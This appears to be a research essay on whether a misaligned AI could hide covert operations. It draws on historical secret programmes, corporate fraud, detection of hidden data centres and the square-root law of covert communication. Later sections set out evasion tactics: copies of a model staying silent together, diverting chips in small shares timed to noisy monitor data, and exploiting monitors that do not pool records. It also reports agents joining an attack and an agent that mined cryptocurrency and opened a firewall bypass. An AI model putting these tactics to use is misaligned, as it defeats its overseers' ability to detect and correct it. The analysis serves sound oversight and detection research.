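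The original paper also made an error in modelling groups that shrink as members die or leave. Its curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become hidden again. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader's comment on the journal's website, pointed this out within days, and Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed it by adding up the hazard over time. The formula for a constant number of participants did not change. In one of the paper's examples, a group starts with 5,000 people and a *p* of five in a million, and half of those remaining leave every ten years. The faulty curve peaked at 12%, whereas the corrected one climbs towards 30% and levels off, because losing participants reduces the future risk but doesn't remove the risk the group has already run.

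### Two secret weapons programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is probably the most famous large secret. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that the project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Because turnover was high, about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945. The project stayed out of public view for about three years, until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

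The American atomic bomb project stayed hidden during World War II even though people talked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes an official history that records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

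These figures allow a rough check on Grimes's estimates of *p*. If the project employed an average of 100,000 people over the last two years of the war, the total is 200,000 worker-years. Fifteen hundred leaks is then about 0.75% per worker per year, nearly 2,000 times Grimes's lower estimate, but none of those leaks exposed the project to the public. The chance of avoiding public exposure for that long is exp(−0.8), or about 45%, if *p* is four in a million, and practically zero if it is 245 in a million. The Manhattan Project therefore fits the low estimate and rules out the high one, at least for a wartime programme where most of the people counted knew little.

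Compartmentalisation helped keep the Manhattan Project secret. According to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, most of the workers had no idea what they were making, so they couldn't have revealed that it was a bomb. The official history gives more weight to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than to the threat of punishment. Those motives probably did less to stop scientists who sympathised with the Soviet Union from sharing what they knew.

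The Soviet government learned of the atomic bomb project long before the American public did. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) names four people who spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Wellerstein puts employment there at a couple of thousand at most, so there was roughly one known spy for every 500 employees. Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950, but Theodore Hall's spying did not become public until 1995, and historians confirmed the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. The spies had strong reasons to tell no one but Moscow. A secret can therefore leak to one party and stay hidden from another, and for a misaligned AI system the only exposure that matters is to people who would stop it.

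The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted much longer. The Soviet Union expanded it at about the time it joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until he defected in 1992, put its staff at about 32,000 and the whole programme's at more than 60,000 in the late 1980s and early 1990s (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*).

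The first important defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, who left in October 1989. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to a University of Maryland presentation (2013). The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a programme ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated. Western governments had therefore already known that something was going on, and mainly the scale had stayed secret for seventeen years. President Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992. According to an article by the biological weapons specialist Raymond Zilinskas, many people outside the security services heard of it only in 1994, when a British newspaper named Pasechnik.

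If the programme averaged 30,000 people over those seventeen years, a *p* of four in a million gives it a 13% chance of lasting that long without a decisive leak. Its survival was therefore unlikely even on Grimes's most generous estimate, but not impossible. It operated in a police state without a free press, where an employee who wanted to expose it had few ways to do so.

Some employees also posed a much greater risk than others. The two main leaks came from an institute director and a deputy head, who knew a great deal and whom foreign governments had reason to believe. Compartmentalisation keeps a secret from junior participants, but somebody has to know enough of the whole to run the programme. It can also weaken when colleagues talk. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared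 to know about decisions at the top, but that its scientists learned some of this from military colleagues while they worked together or relaxed. None of the officers and officials who ran the military side has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that its aims were offensive, and its documents remain classified.

Both programmes are famous because they were huge and stayed hidden for so long, so they aren't typical of large secrets. They show that tens of thousands of people can work on a secret project for years if a state isolates them, checks their backgrounds and punishes those who talk. An AI system hiding from its own developer would not have a state's help in doing these things.

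### Who exposes corporate fraud

Companies cannot lock their employees into secret cities, so their frauds show more clearly how much of the danger of exposure comes from participants. Before their Arthur Andersen study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 to find out who had started the process that exposed it. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, for example, they credit a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for exposing the fraud.

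The company itself revealed about 30% of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees revealed 17%, short sellers 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

Dyck and colleagues believe that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so the share of frauds that employees expose is surprisingly small. The measured share may be somewhat too low, because insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. Even so, a formula like Grimes's, which counts only leaks from insiders, probably leaves out most of what exposes corporate fraud.

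Employees have good reasons to stay silent. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Some had to change industry or move to another town. Despite these risks, fear of legal liability seems to have contributed to the decision to speak up in 35% of the cases, and 29% involved a type of lawsuit that entitles a whistleblower to between 15% and 30% of the money recovered when a company has defrauded the government. Three settled suits of this type paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

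These rewards appear to matter. They are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap could have other causes, but it remained when Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The chance that a participant talks therefore changes with what the participant expects to happen afterwards, which a single value of *p* does not capture.

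### Secrecy against efficiency

Participants also have to work together, and the risk this brings depends on who deals with whom. If forty people all deal with one another directly, they form 780 pairs, and anyone investigators catch can name all the others. If one of the forty is an organiser and the rest deal only with that person, there are 39 pairs, and an ordinary member can name only the organiser. But the organiser can still name everyone, and all the work has to wait for that one person's attention.

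Sociologists call this a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, reconstructed who communicated with whom in three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment. They concluded that the need for concealment had shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency. But the work still limited how the networks could be organised. Fixing the price of large turbines required the firms to exchange more information than fixing the price of switchgear did, and the turbine network was more centralised. Executives with more direct links to other conspirators were also more likely to be convicted.

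The risk of exposure also depends on how often a group has to act. Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit (2007), in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks*, compared a drug-smuggling network with the one behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Smugglers need regular income, so they have to keep communicating and accept the risk. A group that prepares a single attack can wait and limit its contacts. A misaligned AI system with no deadline could presumably do the same, unless its developers were about to replace it or close the security gap it relied on.

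There is little direct evidence on how a group's size affects its risk of discovery. By Grimes's counts, groups of 500 and 30,000 people each kept a secret for six years, and the Soviet programme, whose workforce reached 60,000, kept most of its secret for seventeen. These cases show no tendency for larger groups to fail sooner. But only organisations with strong security attempt secrets on that scale, so the cases can't separate the effect of size from the effect of precautions. Dyck and colleagues found that employees are less likely to expose a fraud in industries with more layers of management. One explanation is that fewer employees in those industries can see what the executives are doing. If so, the risk of exposure depends more on how many people know about the fraud than on how many work at the company.

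### Copies of one model as conspirators

An AI system that does most of its work on computers may need few or no human accomplices. Copies of one model could do what programmers and accountants would do in a human plot. Recruiting people is itself risky because anyone who refuses can report the offer, but a copy may be able to predict another copy's answer without asking. The motives that Dyck and colleagues found among whistleblowers also don't easily apply to copies. A copy has no legal liability to escape, and it can't lose its job and then call a journalist.

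Even if copies sometimes give the plan away, they may not do so independently, and Grimes's formula depends on independence. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is the kind whose copies each have a 1% chance of confessing, and a 90% chance that its copies never confess. The chance that any one copy confesses is then 0.1%. If a thousand participants each had that chance independently, as unrelated people might, the probability that at least one would confess is 63%. For a thousand copies, it is only 10%, because at least one will almost certainly confess if the model is the confessing kind, and none will otherwise. Adding another thousand copies hardly increases the risk. If copies behave roughly this way, the number of participants would limit an AI conspiracy much less than a human one.

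But the similarity between copies also helps the developer. In the example, if the model were the kind that confesses, 500 test runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one confession, and the findings would apply to every copy. With human employees, questioning one doesn't show whether another would keep a secret. Developers can also restart an agent from a saved record of its work and question it hundreds of times in different ways, and it won't remember the earlier attempts. A human suspect faces one interrogation at a time and remembers what the last one covered, which makes it easier to stay consistent.

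This works only if the model doesn't recognise the tests and behave differently in them. A fresh copy also has no information about an operation that other copies have started. It can reveal what it would be willing to do, but not where the hidden jobs are running, unless it can work out what it would have done in the other copies' place. An agent restarted from its own record has more information, but only if the record is complete and the developer has picked the right agent out of thousands.

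A confession also has to persuade somebody. Klein's allegations about the NSA had little effect without proof, and a language model's confession is easier to dismiss because models sometimes make things up. If innocent agents confess in one run out of 1,000, a company with a million runs a day gets 1,000 false confessions daily. However, an engineer can check a confession against the logs, which is much easier than checking a disgruntled employee's story. A confession that names a particular job on a particular machine could be enough to expose the whole operation.

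It is also unclear how similarly copies behave. They start from the same model but receive different instructions, read different documents and work on different tasks, any of which could change what they do. In July 2026, for example, about 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents did not join the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents may not have refused, but we can't assume from these figures that every copy will take part. If each run has a small independent chance of giving the plan away, a large number of runs again raises the risk of exposure. At a chance of one in 100,000 per run, a million runs would produce about ten leaks.

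The frauds suggest how much an AI conspiracy would gain if none of its copies ever informed on it. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 frauds that others brought to light. Removing those exposures would lower a hazard rate of 10% a year to 8.3% and raise the chance of staying hidden for five years from 61% to 66%. The gain would be larger if insiders secretly tipped off journalists in some of the other cases. But most of the exposures in that study came from people with no part in the fraud, and the copies' silence would not stop outsiders from looking.

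An AI system would still need people for any operation that involves building, moving or signing for something. It could perhaps hire contractors who each saw only a harmless piece of the work, as most Manhattan Project workers did. But those workers lived under military security, and their government could investigate leaks. A contractor who starts to wonder about an anonymous client can ask questions or go to the police.

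Changes of management brought many of the frauds to light, and replacing an AI model may expose covert action in the same way. Developers replace their models often. A new model that takes over its predecessor's work would see the unfinished jobs, much as a new chief executive sees the company's books, and might report the ones that nobody had asked for. It might also keep quiet if its training had given it the same aims as the old model.

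## Physical and financial traces of large operations

Copies of an AI model might never inform on one another, but they need chips to run. Somebody has to buy or rent the chips, house them, and supply them with electricity and cooling. Some of these inputs are physically hard to hide. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts must also remove about 100 megawatts of heat.

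Nuclear weapons programmes probably provide the best record of attempts to hide plants on that scale. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or enriched uranium, which has a much larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear sites that countries declare to it, and national intelligence services look for undeclared ones.

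### Five hidden nuclear programmes

Iraq began its secret enrichment programme in 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimate that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses a strong magnetic field to separate lighter uranium ions from heavier ones and takes a great deal of electricity. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had always assumed that they would detect such a project early and that nobody would bother with a technique from World War II.

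Iraq tried to limit the traces its enrichment programme left. It developed its prototypes at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two declared reactors, but their job was to account for declared nuclear material, not to search the other buildings. The main plant, at Tarmiya, got its power through an underground line from a substation several kilometres away. It had no air defences or rows of fences to attract attention, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the separators' huge iron cores from Europe in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories were to finish them. The need for secrecy also limited Iraq's choices. Iraq rejected another enrichment method partly because buying the supplies might have drawn attention, and fear of exposure also led it to build its own power supplies, according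 to ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

Iraq's secret enrichment programme came to light only because of a war. Early in 1991, an American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Heavier raids destroyed the site, but nobody knew what it had been for. After the war, a defector described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project, and in June 1991 UN inspectors photographed about 100 trucks carrying parts of its separators out of the back of a military compound. Iraq then declared its enrichment work. Eight of the 70 planned separators had been running when the war began. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections, estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

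Iran's enrichment site at Natanz stayed secret for a much shorter time. Construction probably began in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003). Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) argues that American intelligence found the site before the Iranian dissident group that usually gets the credit. When the group named the site in August 2002, analysts had been studying satellite images and Iran's purchases for about a year, and had given the site's coordinates to the IAEA about two months earlier. Iran had dug two enormous holes there. The United States also had an informant in the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that most modern enrichment plants use. The IAEA (2003) reports that Iran declared a pilot plant and a much larger commercial plant in February 2003. The pilot plant then had just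 over 100 of its planned 1,000 or so centrifuge casings in place, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003).

Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, Fordow, on 21 September 2009. Four days later the United States, Britain and France announced its existence (Iran Watch, *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a nearly finished building for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed. Commercial satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, though Iran said it had allocated the site to its nuclear agency only in 2007. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) dates the start of work on the enrichment plant to between January 2006 and June 2007. Several governments gave the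 IAEA details of the plant's design that matched what inspectors later saw, which suggests they had documents or a source inside the programme as well as images.

Syria started to build a reactor at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials believed by 2003 that frequent contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists probably concerned a nuclear project, but they didn't know where it was. A tip in 2005 pointed to the region, and a search of satellite images turned up a large building near the Euphrates that was already complete on the outside. It had no visible power lines, large ventilation system or cooling system. Syria had hidden the reactor's shape behind thin walls and a false roof, and piped cooling water along a canyon to an underground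 tank. The Americans confirmed it was a reactor in the spring of 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs from inside the building. Israel bombed it that September, weeks or perhaps months before it could have started up.

North Korea revealed an enrichment plant in 2010 by showing it to the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes the new facility at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. Hecker had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, but the plant held about 2,000, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The CIA had reported in a November 2002 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that North Korea had been seeking large quantities of centrifuge equipment since 2001 and had recently begun building a plant. It isn't clear whether that was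 the plant Hecker saw.

| Programme | Work began | Exposed | What gave it away | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | A defector and inspections after a war | 8 of 70 separators running |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | Satellite images, purchases | Pilot plant about a tenth equipped in early 2003 |
| Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | Foreign intelligence, probably from inside | Nearly built, no centrifuges |
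| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | Foreign contacts, photographs from inside | Nearly ready, no fuel |
| North Korean enrichment | About 2001 | Suspected 2002, seen 2010 | Purchases, then its own government | About 2,000 centrifuges |

### Which traces worked

Power and heat did little to expose any of these programmes, partly because a plant uses little electricity and gives off little heat until it starts operating. Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar all came to light before that point. Iraq's separators were already running, but the country had a lot of spare hydroelectric capacity to power them.

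Purchases were more useful, because a country has to order equipment years before it can operate it. They gave early warning about North Korea and helped analysts identify Natanz, but a purchase seldom shows where the equipment is going. Satellite images could show where a facility was, but often not what it was for. For years, anyone could have bought satellite images of the construction at Fordow. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the United States left an Iraqi centrifuge factory at Furat alone during the Gulf War because it mistook the site for general industry. Information from a person with access often turned a suspicion into a firm conclusion.

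The detection threshold for physical traces also depends partly on which kinds of project analysts have considered. Tarmiya had well over a hundred one-megawatt transformers, but few people had considered electromagnetic separation before the war, so the traces fitted no theory. Once inspectors considered it, the site's purpose became obvious to them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well nuclear inspections had worked. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in every known case the weapons programme was discovered or ended before it had produced a bomb. The stronger system introduced after Iraq has had no known major failures, but an undiscovered programme would not count as a known failure. Discovery also doesn't guarantee a response. Other governments had known about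 North Korea's nuclear programme for many years when it tested its first bomb in 2006.

The traces have also shrunk as the technology has improved. An Iraqi-type electromagnetic separator had a magnet weighing more than 50 tons. Davis and Kay point out that a thousand or more centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, are relatively easy to conceal.

### Finding a secret data centre

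AI chips leave some of the same traces as a nuclear plant. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can see its transmission lines and waste heat, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025).

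Purchases are the other obvious trace, since a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers at Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. With further work, researchers could probably trace many of these too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster. Epoch knew the locations of far fewer chips. It had found the buildings that housed only 15% of them, although it had looked only for large buildings.

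How easily a satellite can find a data centre depends largely on its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* measures size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100 chip:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
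| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In the one test the paper relies on, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres, because a 100-kilowatt customer is one of millions.

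These figures are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If the owner conceals the site, the paper rates satellites, aircraft and electricity records as partly effective against a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective against one with 10,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding a site of the larger size underwater and finds it technically feasible but impractical, mainly because big training runs need constant repairs by hand. It judges an ordinary-looking industrial building to be easier, because the builders could take deliveries in normal shipments and staff could come and go without attracting notice.

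More efficient chips will make concealment easier. Scher and Thiergart report that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need roughly 12 megawatts after five years, about a tenth as much as before. A satellite that could find every site drawing at least 10 megawatts would then miss sites with up to ten times the computing power of those it could miss today.

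Much AI research doesn't need anything that large. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* finds such research harder to detect than historical analogues. It cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, and the paper calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable. It adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

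All of these studies concern secret projects run by states or companies. A state can build a plant in a closed military zone and order chips through a front company. A misaligned AI system would probably have to use chips in someone else's data centre, where the cooling towers and power lines would not look suspicious. Satellites would then be of little use, and investigators would have to look for traces in bills, accounts and computer logs.

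### The rogue replication model

METR described an early version of this threat in 2023 and called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes METR's definition, the capacity of agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". The agents could run through a developer's ordinary paid service without stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. METR returned to the idea in 2024 with its rogue replication model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR's work, describes systems that replicate across computing infrastructure beyond human control, so that switching off a server would no longer stop them.

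The review concluded in August 2025 that models were not yet capable of this. GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, whereas autonomous replication seemed to require tasks lasting weeks. That gap has narrowed quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a METR estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the figure would have reached about 37 hours by December 2026, close to a full working week. The paper also notes that frontier agents have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests, but argues that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one a person has deliberately released.

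METR's 2026 risk assessment focuses on rogue deployments inside AI companies. An agent there already has access to chips, so it doesn't have to find and pay for a host.

### Renting, stealing and diverting chips

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned AI needs sixteen H100s to run. They would draw about 20 kilowatts, a five-hundredth of the power a site must use for satellites to detect it.

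Renting chips leaves a financial trace that grows with the operation. At $2 per chip per hour, an installation of sixteen chips would cost about $280,000 a year, which a profitable small business could hide among its expenses. A thousand such installations would cost $280 million a year. A satellite might detect their 16,000 chips if they were all in one secret building, but not if they were spread across rented data centres. The rental accounts would still need a named holder and a source of money. Each installation could run many agents at once, so these costs limit the amount of computing more than the number of agents.

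An agent without its own copy of the weights is even harder to hide, because every step of its reasoning has to pass through a company that runs the model. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) consider traffic to these companies the most reliable current detection point, since only a few cloud providers run frontier models at scale. They add that these providers can see the traffic and the bills but are not the organisations that currently watch for AI risks. An agent that runs a stolen or freely downloadable model on its own hardware avoids this form of detection.

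Stolen computing capacity costs the AI nothing, but its owner pays for it and may notice the theft. Suppose an AI uses a hundred hijacked installations, and the hazard rate of an owner discovering the theft is 50% a year for each one. On average, about one owner will discover a theft every week. This need not end the operation, because a company can wipe a hijacked machine without learning who had taken it over. But to keep a hundred installations running, the AI has to replace about fifty a year, and each new theft risks leaving evidence that connects it to the others.

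Diverting chips inside the developer's own data centre leaves the least physical evidence, because it requires no new building or customer and the chips would have drawn power anyway. If comparing electricity use with the job log rarely reveals a 0.5% discrepancy, as in the earlier example, an agent in a cluster of 100,000 chips could divert 500 of them, enough for about thirty installations of sixteen chips each. A larger legitimate operation can hide more diverted chips. Iraq's early work at Tuwaitha had a similar advantage, since buildings and electricity use at a declared nuclear site needed no special explanation. Unlike the IAEA at Tuwaitha, a developer owns the whole site and can inspect any job.

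ROME, an Alibaba agent, diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency during its training. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had no instructions to do either. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, confirms the main facts. Later work such as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) treats the case as established, but the evidence comes mainly from the developers, who did not report how many chips the agent diverted or for how long.

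According to the paper, the mining raised costs and took computing power away from training, but it was discovered through firewall alarms rather than through either of these effects. Mining cryptocurrency normally requires communication with outside computers. If ROME had used the same chips for work that stayed inside the data centre, the firewall would have had no traffic to flag, and the developers would have had to notice the missing computing power instead.

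## How repeated small actions add up to evidence

An agent can make missing computing power hard to notice by taking only a little at a time. In the earlier example, a single comparison of a cluster's electricity use with its job log hardly ever revealed a discrepancy of 0.5%, so an agent could take 500 of 100,000 chips with little risk of being detected that way. The risk grows if the company repeats the comparison every hour, because the discrepancy adds up while the random errors partly cancel out.

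### The square-root law

Suppose a monitor makes *n* observations, each with an independent random error whose typical size (standard deviation) is σ. Covert activity shifts every observation by δ, so after *n* observations the shifts add up to *n*δ. The errors add up more slowly because some are positive and some negative. Their variances add, which gives the total a variance of *n*σ² and a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The strength of the evidence is the total shift divided by the typical size of the total error:

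evidence = *n*δ ÷ σ√*n* = √*n* × δ/σ

Suppose each hourly comparison has an error of 1.5% of the cluster's power, and the agent diverts 0.5%. The diversion shifts one comparison by a third of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from noise. A hundred comparisons, which take about four days, together give 3.3 standard deviations.

How likely the monitor is to notice also depends on how many false alarms it tolerates. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the chances are as follows:

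| Evidence, in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3.29 | 95% |

An agent that wants to limit its risk has to keep the evidence below some constant *c*. Each shift can then be at most *c*σ/√*n*, and the total hidden effect at most

*n*δ = *c*σ√*n*

This is the square-root law. With a hundred times as many observations, the agent can hide ten times as much activity in total, but the hidden share of all activity falls tenfold. In the cluster, an agent that accepts evidence of one standard deviation has these limits:

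| Hourly comparisons | Chips it can divert | Share of the cluster | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.015% | 150,000 |

Over 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months, the agent can use only 15 chips at a time, one fewer than the installation in the earlier example needed. The law slows the agent down, but the total it takes keeps growing. By the end of that period, it has taken computing time worth $300,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

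The agent also has to choose the size of its actions without knowing how long the monitoring will last. If it takes 150 chips because it expects 100 comparisons, then continues at that rate for 10,000, the evidence rises from one standard deviation to ten. The same happens if the monitor's error is ten times smaller than the agent believes. Stopping doesn't remove the evidence already in the logs, which the company can analyse years later with a better test.

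An agent can do somewhat better by taking more when the noise is greater. For a given amount of evidence, it hides the most by making each shift proportional to the variance of that observation. If the monitor's typical error is twice as large at night, the variance is four times as large, so the agent would take four times as many chips then.

### The law for hidden messages

The square-root law comes from research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent object. The sender might slightly change some of the pixels in a photograph, while a detector looks for statistical signs of the changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) states that an image with four times as many pixels can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection. *Information Forensics and Security* (Barni, Campisi and colleagues, 2023) explains that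 the law also applies across images, so a sender who transmits *n* images has to keep the total hidden message proportional to √*n* to avoid near-certain detection. It also recommends hiding changes in sand, grass or trees rather than in a blue sky, because changes are harder to detect in noisy data. For the same reason, an agent diverting chips should do so when the electricity data are noisy.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie hears either random noise alone or noise plus Alice's signal. If α is his false alarm rate and β is the chance that he misses a real transmission, then α + β = 1 when he guesses. Bash and colleagues showed that Alice can keep α + β as close to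 1 as she likes while sending a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, either Willie eventually becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

The reason is much the same as in the cluster. Alice's signal adds a little power to the noise, and Willie can measure the average power over *n* readings with an error that shrinks as 1/√*n*, so Alice has to reduce her power at the same rate to stay hidden. At very low power, the number of bits per use is proportional to the power, so *n* uses carry about *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n* bits. Alice and Bob also have to share a secret code in advance, and Alice has to send even less if she doesn't know a minimum level for Willie's noise.

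*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extended the law to a broad class of channels and calculated the constant in front of √*n*. *First and Second Order Asymptotics in Covert Communication* (Tahmasbi and Bloch, 2017) found the constant for a warden with chosen rates of false alarms and missed detections, on channels with two input symbols. This constant contains the sum of two numbers from the normal distribution, one for each error rate. If both rates are 5%, the sum is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29, as in the last row of the detection table above.

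These results don't show how much a warden gains from knowing more about the ordinary traffic. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Willie knows everything he could physically find out about that traffic, including its timing and protocols. He reconstructs the traffic as well as he can, subtracts it from what he hears and tests the remainder. Alice can still hide a number of bits proportional to √*n*, but the constant is proportional to the variance of the remainder. If better information removes three quarters of that variance, she can hide only a quarter as many bits.

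The monitor of a computing cluster could do something similar by predicting how much power each job should draw and looking only at the difference between the predicted and measured draw. This would reduce the total that could be hidden without changing how that total grows. The improvement is limited because the meter would have some error even if the predictions were perfect. The proof by Ahmadi and colleagues also requires Willie to know the variance of the remainder, which may be harder in a cluster whose workload changes every week.

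### When small actions stay hidden

The law fails if the monitor doesn't pool its records. A monitor that judges each observation separately and then discards it never accumulates evidence, so an agent can repeat the same small action indefinitely and the total grows in proportion to *n*. Partial pooling helps less than one might expect. Suppose 100 teams each keep a hundredth of the records and never compare them. The agent can then hide *c*σ√(*n*/100) from each team, which adds up to ten times what it could hide from one monitor with all the records. With *c* = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, about 26 teams would raise an alarm instead of the usual five. Counting the alarms across teams would reveal this excess, but that is already a form of pooling.

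An unknown baseline is a harder problem. If the monitor doesn't know within 0.5% how much power the cluster should draw, a steady diversion of 0.5% could pass for normal use. More observations measure the total more precisely but don't show how much of it is legitimate. Radio engineers can create this uncertainty on purpose. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a helper who transmits noise of varying power, so that the monitor can't tell whether a change in power comes from the sender. The sender can then transmit a number of bits proportional to *n*, the number of channel uses.

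The observer's not knowing when to look matters much less. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result that when a transmitter secretly picks one of *T* time slots, the amount of information she can hide grows only with the square root of log *T*. Going from a thousand possible slots to a million therefore lets Alice send only about 41% more.

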